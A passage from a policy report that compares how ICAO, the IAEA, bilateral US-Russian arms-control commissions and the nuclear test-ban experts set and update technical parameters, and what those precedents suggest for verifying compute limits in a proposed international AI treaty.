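| 85 per cent of 2019 | 85 | 190,000 tonnes |
| All of 2019 | 100 | 48,000 tonnes |

In June 2020 the ICAO Council changed the emissions baseline to 2019 alone for the pilot phase, which ran from 2021 to 2023. Traffic had not recovered, so airlines owed nothing for those three years. ICAO's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, settled on 85 per cent of 2019 emissions for 2024 onwards. Governments acted within months because the original baseline had become much more expensive than they expected, not because anyone disputed the emissions measurements. A political body can evidently update a parameter quickly if the update lightens the obligation.

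Governments left experts the narrower question of whether carbon-credit programmes meet criteria approved by the Council, such as that a project would not have happened without the money from credits. A Technical Advisory Body, whose members governments nominate, recommends programmes, and the Council decides. In March 2023 the Council approved only two programmes for 2024 to 2026 and left several large ones waiting until they had met further conditions. The experts' strict reading of the criteria prevailed, even though it kept many cheap credits off the market. It helped that governments had agreed on the criteria before they knew which programmes would fail. Gehring expects less bargaining over exceptions under that condition.

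### What makes states comply

ICAO can't fine a government or ground an airline by its own decision. The Council can decide disputes between members under Article 84. If an airline defies a final ruling, members must close their airspace to it, and a state in default can lose its vote. Governments have rarely used this procedure. Most of the pressure to comply comes from audits and from how other countries respond to the results.

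ICAO has audited governments since 1999. Its auditors examine the national authority that licenses pilots and oversees airlines, and don't certify airlines. They work through a standard list of questions, and a country's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The average at the end of 2024 was 68.67 per cent, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Accident investigation had the lowest average of the eight areas, at 56 per cent. Among countries with more than one audit since the present method began, 50 results went up and 39 went down. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits work, but the evidence is weak because so many results declined. Fatal accidents have also become rarer for many reasons besides audits.

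ICAO calls its most serious audit findings "significant safety concerns". It identified eleven between 2022 and 2024, and nine were still unresolved at the end of that period, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO 2025). Governments also postponed ten safety audits or related visits in those three years, and asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the separate security audits.

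A bad audit harms a country when its airlines lose foreign routes as a result. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has checked whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines can't open new routes to the United States or add flights to existing ones. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006 and has at times banned all or nearly all of a country's airlines, as it did with Indonesia's in 2007.

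After ICAO found a significant safety concern in Thailand in early 2015, three foreign governments imposed far greater losses on Thai airlines than ICAO could have. Japan and South Korea soon stopped the airlines from adding flights. ICAO published the concern in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. The Thai government rewrote its aviation law and had the airlines recertified, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The United States didn't restore the rating until April 2025.

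Russia's case shows the limits of this pressure. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, sanctions required Western leasing companies to take back hundreds of aircraft. Russia put many of them on its own register while they were still registered abroad, although Article 18 forbids double registration. ICAO raised a significant safety concern that year, and it was still open at the end of 2024. Russian airlines had already lost their access to Europe and North America, so the warning put little further access at risk.

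Private companies add to the pressure on governments to follow the standards. An aircraft may pass between airlines in several countries during its life, so leasing companies want maintenance records that the next country will accept. Insurers commonly make cover depend on a valid certificate of airworthiness. Airlines would find it very expensive to train crews and equip aircraft for different rules at each border. On most subjects, therefore, a government that files a difference makes it harder for its own airlines to operate.

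### Differences that nobody declares

ICAO's opt-out rule depends on governments reporting honestly when they don't follow a standard, and many lack the means to do so. ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) cites audits in which more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying their differences from the standards and notifying ICAO of them. By the 2022–2024 audits, just over 60 per cent of audited states had such a system, but 80 per cent had trouble identifying significant differences and publishing them in the official handbook that pilots and airlines consult.

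Most of the reasons are mundane. The 2013 paper mentions frequent amendments, small and poorly trained staffs, ambiguous wording and the need to translate standards into languages that ICAO doesn't use. Some standards prescribe a level of performance but leave the method open, which makes it hard to tell whether a national rule differs. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states reported, in some cases taking an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, so states gained little by reporting on time. An electronic filing system has since helped, and 188 states had used it by June 2024, according to slides from ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024).

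These figures don't include the undeclared differences themselves. Counting those would require comparing thousands of standards with the law and practice of 193 countries. But the figures add to Gehring's doubts about reading silence as consent, because a silent government may have adopted the standard or may not have read it yet. Overstretched ministries would be less of a problem for an AI treaty, since only a few countries can train the largest AI models. Deliberate silence from a capable government would be a greater concern.

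### An ICAO for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to apply this system to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Each government would regulate its own AI developers, and the organisation would check whether that government's rules and enforcement met international standards. Members would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The paper also draws on the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls to put pressure on them.

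An organisation that certified countries would need a much smaller staff than one that licensed every developer, and it wouldn't need to hold companies' code. Governments would keep direct power over their own firms, which makes the plan easier to accept than MIRI's joint inspections. But aviation audits show that a national authority can have a decent overall score and still fail to resolve known safety problems. Resolving them is the weakest of the eight elements that ICAO scores, at 57 per cent.

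No government has set up such an organisation. The idea survives mainly in research, where it now relies more on controlling chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an International AI Agency certify national rules and that a separate Secure Chips Agreement bar uncertified countries from importing advanced chips. Governments could begin with a register of chips and random audits. *International AI Institutions* also records proposals to extend the AI work of existing bodies, including ICAO, instead of founding a new one. In January 2025 the United States issued a national version of the chip condition, a rule that tied other countries' access to American AI chips to security requirements and to their place in a three-tier ranking. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

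The penalty that makes ICAO's standards effective seems to be missing for AI, because AI companies don't need landing rights. An airline can't sell a ticket to Paris unless France lets its aircraft land, and once the aircraft is on the ground, Article 16 of the Chicago Convention lets French officials search it and read its papers. A developer can train a model at home and offer it over the internet, so nothing that foreign inspectors could examine has to cross a border.

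Belfield argues that AI developers need imported hardware, even though they don't need foreign runways as airlines do. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government that lost access to those chip suppliers would find it hard to build a frontier data centre. Trager and colleagues add the threat of losing customers, which matters to any company that wants to sell AI services in Europe or the United States.

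This is a good answer for most countries, which have no advanced chip industry and would depend on imports for years. It is weaker for the United States and China, the two that matter most. The United States designs the leading chips and controls much of their supply, so it isn't clear who would withhold them from an American company. China already faces export controls and is developing its own chips. Its position is something like Russia's in aviation, with part of the penalty imposed before any treaty exists. Unlike landing rights, chips also require permission only once. An airline that loses its access stops flying the route the next day, but a data centre already full of chips can keep training models until the chips wear out or become obsolete.

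Threatening to deny market access also leaves gaps. Customs officers can't easily tell whether a company used an uncertified model to design a product, and anyone can copy a model released for download. The threat would work best against large companies that sell AI directly to foreign businesses, because those customers want contracts, support and legal certainty. It would do little against a government that wanted a powerful model for its own use.

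Belfield also expects the compute threshold for regulation to rise over time, so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. If a rising threshold is updated slowly, the main effect is that inspectors examine some models they could have skipped. MIRI's threshold falls over time, so slow updates would let dangerous models escape the limit. ICAO's ordinary procedure would be tolerable for Belfield's threshold, but a better precedent for MIRI's is the Council's battery ban, which took effect within six weeks.

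## How the IAEA sets and updates its technical parameters

Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set the figure that most inspections are based on, whereas governments vote on every aviation standard. The inspections are part of the IAEA's safeguards, which are checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors need to know how much missing plutonium should worry them. No treaty gives a figure, and the Agency has used 8 kilograms since the 1970s. Governments have a quick procedure for updating two technical lists from 1997, but they have never used it.

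### Who decides what

The Secretariat plans and carries out inspections under a Director General, and its staff may not take instructions from any government. The Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of the full membership. Rafael Grossi has held the post since 2019.

The Board is the political body. Each of its 35 member states has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides most questions, though the budget needs two-thirds. Abstentions don't count, and no member has a veto. The Board usually looks for consensus and votes only when that fails.

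The Director General also appoints outside experts to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), which dates from 1975. The group gives technical advice but cannot make decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | Effect on a state |
|---|---|---|
| How much missing material counts as significant | Secretariat, with advice from SAGSI | Indirect, through the way inspectors plan their work |
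| Inspection plan for a country | Secretariat, after consulting that country | Limited to rights the Agency already has there |
| Adding a new nuclear material | Board | Binds only a state that accepts the addition |
| Changing the two lists of 1997 | Board, on advice from government experts | Binds after four months, without ratification |
| Finding that a state broke its safeguards agreement | Board | Takes effect at once |
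| Sanctions | UN Security Council | Binds all UN members |

The Board can add materials to the legal definition of nuclear material, but an addition applies to a state only if that state accepts it. Neptunium, a reactor by-product that could be used in a weapon, is still outside the definition. The Agency monitors it under a separate scheme with the countries concerned.

### A number that the staff look after

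The standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, sets the aim of detecting in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but doesn't specify the amounts. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium.

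The figures probably go back to a 1967 UN expert report on nuclear weapons. SAGSI recommended them in the late 1970s, and the Agency published them in its first glossary in 1980. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman as observing that inspection goals are still based on them.

A second set of estimates, called conversion times, determines how often inspectors visit. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components if it had prepared everything else beforehand. The glossary puts it at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched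 uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the estimated conversion time for plutonium metal.

A state could take 8 kg in one go or remove a little at a time over a year. The slow method is harder to catch in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, because inspectors can't count it as they count fuel rods. They have to draw up a balance, usually once a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

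With perfect measurements, the result at an honest plant would be zero. Suppose that a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and that the measurement error is 1 per cent, roughly what the Agency expects of such plants. The standard error is then 80 kg. If inspectors want false alarms in no more than 5 per cent of cases, they can raise an alarm only when more than 1.645 × 80 kg, or 132 kg, seems to be missing. To give them a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss has to exceed that level by the same margin again:

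smallest reliably detectable loss = 2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

The smallest loss that an annual plutonium balance could detect at the plant is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. To detect a loss of 8 kg a year by this method alone, the plant would need to cut its measurement error to about 0.03 per cent. Monthly balances would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kg a month, because only a twelfth of the plutonium passes through between balances, but that is still more than 8 kg. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and sensors that run unattended. They plan to rely heavily on such equipment at a plutonium fuel plant under construction in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

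### Is 8 kilograms too much?

In a 1995 paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine argued that the Agency's values are several times too high. They thought the values assumed an early, crude design, and that a state with better technical knowledge would need much less material. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary.

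The Agency describes a significant quantity as a planning value that allows for material lost in conversion and manufacture, not as a critical mass or the amount in a finished weapon. This answers part of the criticism, since a state might have to divert 8 kg to end up with much less. But a significant quantity is defined as the amount for which the possibility of making a weapon cannot be ruled out, and when experts disagree about that amount, a cautious reading would favour the lower number.

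The plutonium value has probably stayed at 8 kg more because of money than physics. Moore estimates that a value of 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, and the Agency is chronically short of funds, so any change becomes a political dispute among its members. The Secretariat can revise the number on expert advice, but governments control the budget needed to act on it. At a very large plant, a lower number might not improve detection much, because the measurement error is already many times larger than 8 kg.

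The staff have had more success in updating their methods. Between 2019 and 2024 the Secretariat rewrote its procedure for planning inspections in countries where it is satisfied that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. Staff now list the routes by which a country could obtain one significant quantity, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate on the shortest routes and the most sensitive materials. Experts from 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, helped set standard times for these routes. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied the procedure to 45 countries.

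The Board did not have to vote on the new procedure, because the Secretariat held that it left every state's rights and duties unchanged. The Secretariat did consult 25 Board members informally. Russia and others had objected to an earlier version of this country-by-country approach, and the Director General had to explain it to the Board in two reports, in 2013 and 2014. The new procedure had to fit the existing budget, and the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell in almost every country.

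### The power to update two lists

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme with imported equipment while the Agency was checking the sites Iraq had declared. The Board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements under which states report more and inspectors may visit more places. By June 2025, 144 states had an additional protocol in force.

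The Additional Protocol has two technical lists. Annex I names 15 activities, such as making centrifuge parts, and states must report the scale of each one every year. Annex II covers specialised equipment and materials, such as reactor vessels, and states must report exports of them every quarter. The IAEA compares the reports with each other and with trade data. An export that appears in the trade data but in no report may lead inspectors to something a state has hidden.

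Article 16(b) lets the Board change both lists in these steps:

1. The Board sets up a working group of experts, which any member state may join.
2. The group advises the Board on the proposed change.
3. The Board adopts the change.
4. Four months later, the change applies to every additional protocol in force.

On paper, this is one of the strongest update rules in any treaty system, because states cannot opt out of a change and no parliament has to ratify it. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023) explain in *Panel Discussion* that the drafters wanted all the protocols to change together so that states would not report against different lists.

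In *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2023), Goodman of the US State Department and Stern of Brookhaven National Laboratory report that nobody has formally proposed an update since 1997. Annex II is essentially a copy of a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, was using in the mid-1990s. The club has revised its list 13 times since then. The IAEA's account of its safeguards work in the year to June 2025 records no step towards updating the annexes.

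Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, considered 38 technologies that the annexes miss or cover poorly. The suppliers added special valves for centrifuge plants to their own list in 2007, but Annex II doesn't explicitly mention them. It also omits electrorefiners, which some newer methods of reprocessing spent fuel use. Its entry on coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997, so two exporters could reasonably disagree about which pumps to report. An update might also shorten the lists. Mayhew points out in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that nuclear-grade graphite has become so much easier to obtain that reports on it may no longer be worth collecting.

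### Why nobody has used it

In 1996 most states in the drafting committee agreed that the lists would need regular updates, but they disagreed about who should approve them. Some wanted to require approval from the General Conference, where every member has a vote, or from each state with a protocol. Others thought this would take too long. Belgium proposed the compromise that became Article 16(b), under which the Board decides but any member state can send an expert to the working group.

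The committee rejected proposals to let the Secretariat choose these experts, so each one would represent a government. It also agreed that the group would follow the Board's established practice, which Goodman and Stern take to mean consensus. A country without a seat on the Board could therefore block a joint recommendation. The group could still send the Board a set of options, and a majority of the Board could legally adopt one. But the Board prefers consensus, so it is unlikely to outvote a minority over a technical detail such as a list of valves.

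The easy update rule also helped the negotiators put off hard questions. They argued at length over whether Annex I should cover the production of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons. The chair suggested adopting only the items everyone accepted, since the Board could add others later, but tritium is still not on the list.

The Board came closest to a review in 2005, when it created a committee, open to all members, to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. In 2006 the Secretariat suggested to the committee that reviewing the annexes would be useful. The committee met six times over two years and could not agree on any recommendation. Mayhew blames the failure on a process that was political from the start, and Sevini and colleagues call it a template for how not to carry out a technical review.

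Sevini and colleagues found that the Secretariat and the member states would each prefer the other to take the first step in updating Annex II. Some governments may fear that a longer list would force them to change their laws, and others may distrust a list that came from the suppliers. Mayhew warns that states can mistake Annex II for an export control, although it only requires them to report what they have sold.

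Article 16(b) seems to need a fixed schedule for reviews. The ozone treaty requires a review at least every four years, so no government has to justify starting one. Because Article 16(b) has no schedule, somebody has to propose a change, and other governments will ask why and at whom it is aimed. The longer the power goes unused, the more provocative the first proposal will look. Mayhew recommends regular reviews partly to keep the procedure from weakening through disuse.

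Sevini and colleagues propose starting with informal talks between the Secretariat and a few countries that own the relevant technology, gradually bringing in more states, and setting up the formal working group only near the end. SAGSI could study the gaps beforehand, as long as it did not seem to replace the working group. Goodman and Stern suggest updating a separate list, used by a voluntary reporting scheme from 1993. The Board updated that list in 1994 and 1996, so there is some precedent. But few of the 35 states that joined the scheme still send reports, so a better list would bring in little new information unless the others resumed reporting.

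### Why the suppliers' lists keep changing

Unlike the Board, two informal groups have revised their lists of nuclear equipment subject to export controls. The Zangger Committee began in 1971, when exporting countries met to work out which equipment the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed them to sell only under safeguards. It published its list in 1974 and had revised it 14 times by 2020. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published stricter guidelines in 1978, with a slightly longer list.

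The suppliers also reacted faster than the IAEA's members to the discovery in Iraq. By 1992 they had a second list, for "dual-use" goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and they had revised it 11 times by 2022. The IAEA's members did not agree on the text of the Additional Protocol until 1997, and each state then had to bring its own protocol into force.

Both groups decide by consensus, just as the IAEA's expert group would, so the voting rule can't explain the difference. Their members have more in common, since they all sell nuclear equipment and each wants its competitors to face the same restrictions. The groups also meet regularly, which makes revisions routine. Their lists have no legal force of their own, and each government applies them through its national export law, so a state that accepts a revision does not give an international body any new power over it.

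Under this arrangement, countries outside the groups have no say over lists that affect what they can buy. Consensus works less well when the question is openly political. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China's opposition kept it out for years.

For AI, the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them could keep a common list in much the same way, but governments would probably not let a treaty adopt changes to it automatically. In 1993, the Secretariat proposed that the voluntary reporting scheme use the suppliers' list "as amended from time to time". The Board accepted the list but insisted on approving each amendment itself, even though no state had to take part in the scheme. Governments would probably want at least as much control over a binding limit on AI.

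### Iran and the loss of access

All these procedures assume that inspectors can get in. Since June 2025 they have been unable to enter most of Iran's important nuclear sites.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The Agency planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States joined in later that month. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three known operating enrichment plants. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

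Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections, which Grossi called "an important step in the right direction" (IAEA, 2025). Iran ended the agreement ten weeks later, in November, after the Board passed a resolution pressing for more information, according to the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, in *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency*. The Agency stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of a new war. It has since resumed inspections only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

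In another IAEA (2026) statement, Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the Agency had lost track of material that included 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the estimate before the attacks as 440.9 kg, enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month, but they have been unable to check on this material for well over a year.

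The Board's voting rule worked as intended on 9 September 2026, when the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the decision but could not block it. Because both can veto action in the Security Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely. The IAEA's Statute requires it to notify the Council of matters within the Council's competence, but the Agency does not control the response.

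Iran's ambassador told the Board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle remained and inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Grossi says that Iran will not cooperate until there is a wider political agreement (Mint, *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*).

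Iran also points out that Israel attacked within a day of the Board's finding in June 2025, and accuses the Board members who sponsored it of a hidden agenda. The timing doesn't prove a hidden agenda, but a government that expects air strikes to follow a technical finding has a reason to keep inspectors out or keep them from finding anything. MIRI's draft AI treaty, which allows military force as a last resort, could give governments the same reason.

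### An IAEA for AI?

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of it the following month. Belfield's proposal for an agency that certifies national rules and MIRI's September 2025 draft both borrow from the IAEA model.

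Critics object that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they knew what a nuclear weapon could do and which materials it needed. Researchers still dispute how dangerous larger AI models are, and no law of physics connects 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with a catastrophe. The history of the significant quantity partly answers this objection. Inspectors have used it for more than 45 years, even though many experts reject the number, because governments only had to accept it as a guide to where and how often to inspect. A compute threshold that triggers an inspection could work the same way. A threshold above which training is banned would need much firmer agreement, because companies that exceeded it would have to give up what they were building. Leaving the value unchanged would also do more harm in AI, because training methods keep improving, while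 the properties of plutonium don't change.

Another objection is that inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a finished AI model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Supporters reply that training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity, and that inspectors can find the building and count the chips.

Counting chips would still leave a problem like the one at the plutonium plant. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 32 chip-years. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could do that more than 3,000 times in a year. If inspectors could not account for 1 per cent of that year's work, the gap could hide about 31 training runs at MIRI's limit. They would therefore have to check what the chips were running as well as how many there were, which is much more intrusive. Counting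 chips would also not help them recover a model that someone had already trained and copied.

The third common objection is the Agency's record of failures. It missed Iraq's secret programme, North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium. Defenders answer that these were different kinds of failure. In Iraq, the Agency lacked the authority to look beyond declared sites, and its members later gave it more. In North Korea, its inspectors found in 1992 that plutonium samples did not match the government's declaration, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

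This defence is fair to the inspectors, but an AI agency that needed a failure like the one in Iraq before it got adequate powers might get them too late. The wider powers that followed Iraq took six years to negotiate, and in June 2025, 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no additional protocol in force.

The comparison has another weakness, which is harder to answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections voluntarily, at facilities they choose. A limit on AI training would mainly restrict the United States and China, whose position in AI resembles that of the nuclear powers more than that of the countries the IAEA normally inspects. Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear arsenals through treaties with each other and did not ask the IAEA to set or police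 the limits.

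## How rival states agree technical changes in arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) maintained their nuclear treaties through joint commissions, with one delegation from each country and no independent staff. Each side could block any change, and many of the relevant facts were military secrets. An AI treaty between the United States and China would start from a similar position. Scher and colleagues cite several of these nuclear treaties as precedents for letting each country check the other's compliance itself. The commissions were good at keeping inspection procedures workable but much less successful when a technical question decided which weapons a country could build.

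### Commissions with two members

The earliest such commission was the Standing Consultative Commission, created in 1972 to oversee the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and the proceedings stayed private unless both governments agreed to publish them. Later treaties on medium-range and long-range missiles had similar commissions. The last was the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

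New START let its commission change the treaty's technical protocol if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations" (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database). Any other change was an amendment that both countries had to ratify. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the State Department fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) presents this limit on the commission as a protection for the Senate's constitutional role. Under the same wording, a US-China commission could change how inspectors count FLOP, but probably not the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

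The commission had to meet in Geneva at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and whenever either side asked. *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis, adds that each side could put any question within the commission's remit on the agenda. Neither side could therefore keep a complaint off the agenda, but either could reject any proposal, which left the existing text in place.

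The public learned little about these meetings. The fifth session lasted two weeks, but the U.S. Department of State's *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) mentions only "practical issues" and one decision, on the number of missile launches for which the two sides would exchange flight data that year. Written agreements, however, were normally public. The two sides made eight numbered agreements between 2012 and 2017, starting with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). One extended the period for discussing the exchange of flight data from the first 65 days of each year to the first 120. Another set a tolerance of three centimetres for the position of the cover that hid the warheads on an American Trident missile during inspections.

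Much of this work involved protecting secrets, as in Agreement Number 7 of April 2017. Inspectors sometimes checked whether an object gave off neutrons to confirm that it was not a nuclear warhead. An instrument that also measured gamma rays might have revealed something about a warhead's design. The commission updated the list of American detectors and agreed that any detector able to measure radiation other than neutrons had to leave the host country. Each side could put its own seals on the equipment cases, and inspectors could service the detectors only at the point of entry, with their hosts watching.

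AI inspectors would face the same difficulty, because they would need to find out how much computation a training run used without learning how to copy the model. Scher and colleagues would give officials supervised access to all the training code and data, and forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices away. This access would reveal much more than a neutron count does. A joint commission might be good at designing narrower checks, because each country would both inspect and be inspected, and so would have to grant the same access it demanded.

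New START also used a version of the opt-out rule for minor matters. If one side wanted to use a new type of aircraft to carry its inspectors, the change took effect after three months unless the other side disagreed.

### The dispute over missile defence

The Standing Consultative Commission spent almost four years on a harder question, which was how to distinguish defences against long-range strategic missiles from defences against shorter-range ones. The ABM Treaty restricted only the first kind and set no numerical threshold between them. By the early 1990s the United States was developing interceptors that were meant for shorter-range missiles but might also stop some strategic ones.

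The physics was fairly clear. A missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres reaches about 5 kilometres per second, and an intercontinental missile about 7. In September 1997 the two sides, joined by three other former Soviet republics, agreed to allow interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second, as long as they were not tested against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or further than 3,500 kilometres. They accepted the same limits on test targets for faster interceptors, but could not agree on whether the treaty allowed such interceptors, so they left each government to judge whether its own system complied.

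Even the part they had settled did not take effect. Republicans in the US Senate insisted that it was a substantive change requiring the Senate's consent, and President Clinton never submitted it. According to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament decided in 2000 that START II, a treaty with deeper cuts in nuclear weapons, could enter into force only if the United States ratified the 1997 agreements. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect.

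The experts could calculate how fast missiles fly, but the choice of a boundary decided which American programmes could go ahead. Definitions in an AI treaty could similarly decide which projects go ahead. MIRI's draft counts the total number of operations in a training run or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a commission agreed to count only 16-bit equivalents, with an 8-bit operation counting as half, a developer using 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations under the same limit. A treaty that let experts revise definitions but reserved thresholds for governments would have to address such changes.

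Secrecy made disputes about cheating even harder to settle. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles prohibited. It did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources, and Russia complained that the evidence was too vague to answer. The treaty's commission met twice about the accusation without result, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The treaty had no neutral staff who could have examined both sides' evidence in confidence. The technical body MIRI proposes could do that, if the two governments trusted it with their intelligence.

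### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the commission last met in October 2021. After invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume and called off a commission meeting planned for November 2022. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension, only for withdrawal on three months' notice. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, but both countries said they still observed the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States had the right to call a commission meeting, but Russia would not attend.

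New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in February 2021 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty* (2022)). President Putin offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two governments negotiated a replacement. President Trump refused and called the treaty "badly negotiated" (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026)). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without any binding limit on their arsenals.

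American officials objected that the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The commission did not have the power to make changes that would have met either objection. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but no negotiations are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

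When the treaty ended, the commission, inspections and data exchange ended along with the limits. Drafters of an AI treaty could separate these from the limits, so that the two countries would keep meeting and exchanging information even if they could not agree to renew a compute threshold. Deciding early how a third AI power could join would also help, since under MIRI's rules that country would have a veto too.

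### Test-ban monitoring before the treaty

Governments had experts design and try out the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban long before they agreed on a treaty. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool seismic data to detect underground explosions. Governments sent the experts, and the group worked by consensus, so any country could block its conclusions.

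The group's narrow mandate made agreement easier. It could describe a monitoring system but not judge whether the system was good enough to verify a ban, so a government could take part without moving any closer to a treaty. In 1978 the group proposed a network of about 50 stations. It then ran three large tests:

1. In late 1984, stations in 37 countries spent two months exchanging basic measurements, such as when each seismic signal arrived and how strong it was.
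2. In 1991, countries exchanged full recordings of ground movement for six weeks. The Soviet Union had long resisted sharing these.
3. From January 1995, a prototype network sent data continuously to a centre near Washington.

The group changed its design in response to the tests, and after the second one it replaced its plan for several international data centres with a proposal for a single centre. A core of stations would report continuously, and others would supply data on request.

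Formal negotiations began in January 1994 and took just over two and a half years. Negotiators used the group's plan for the seismic part of the network, with 50 primary stations and 120 auxiliary ones. They added stations to detect explosions in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others to sample the air for radioactive material. India blocked the final text at the Geneva conference in August 1996, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. The treaty opened for signature that September, two decades after the group began.

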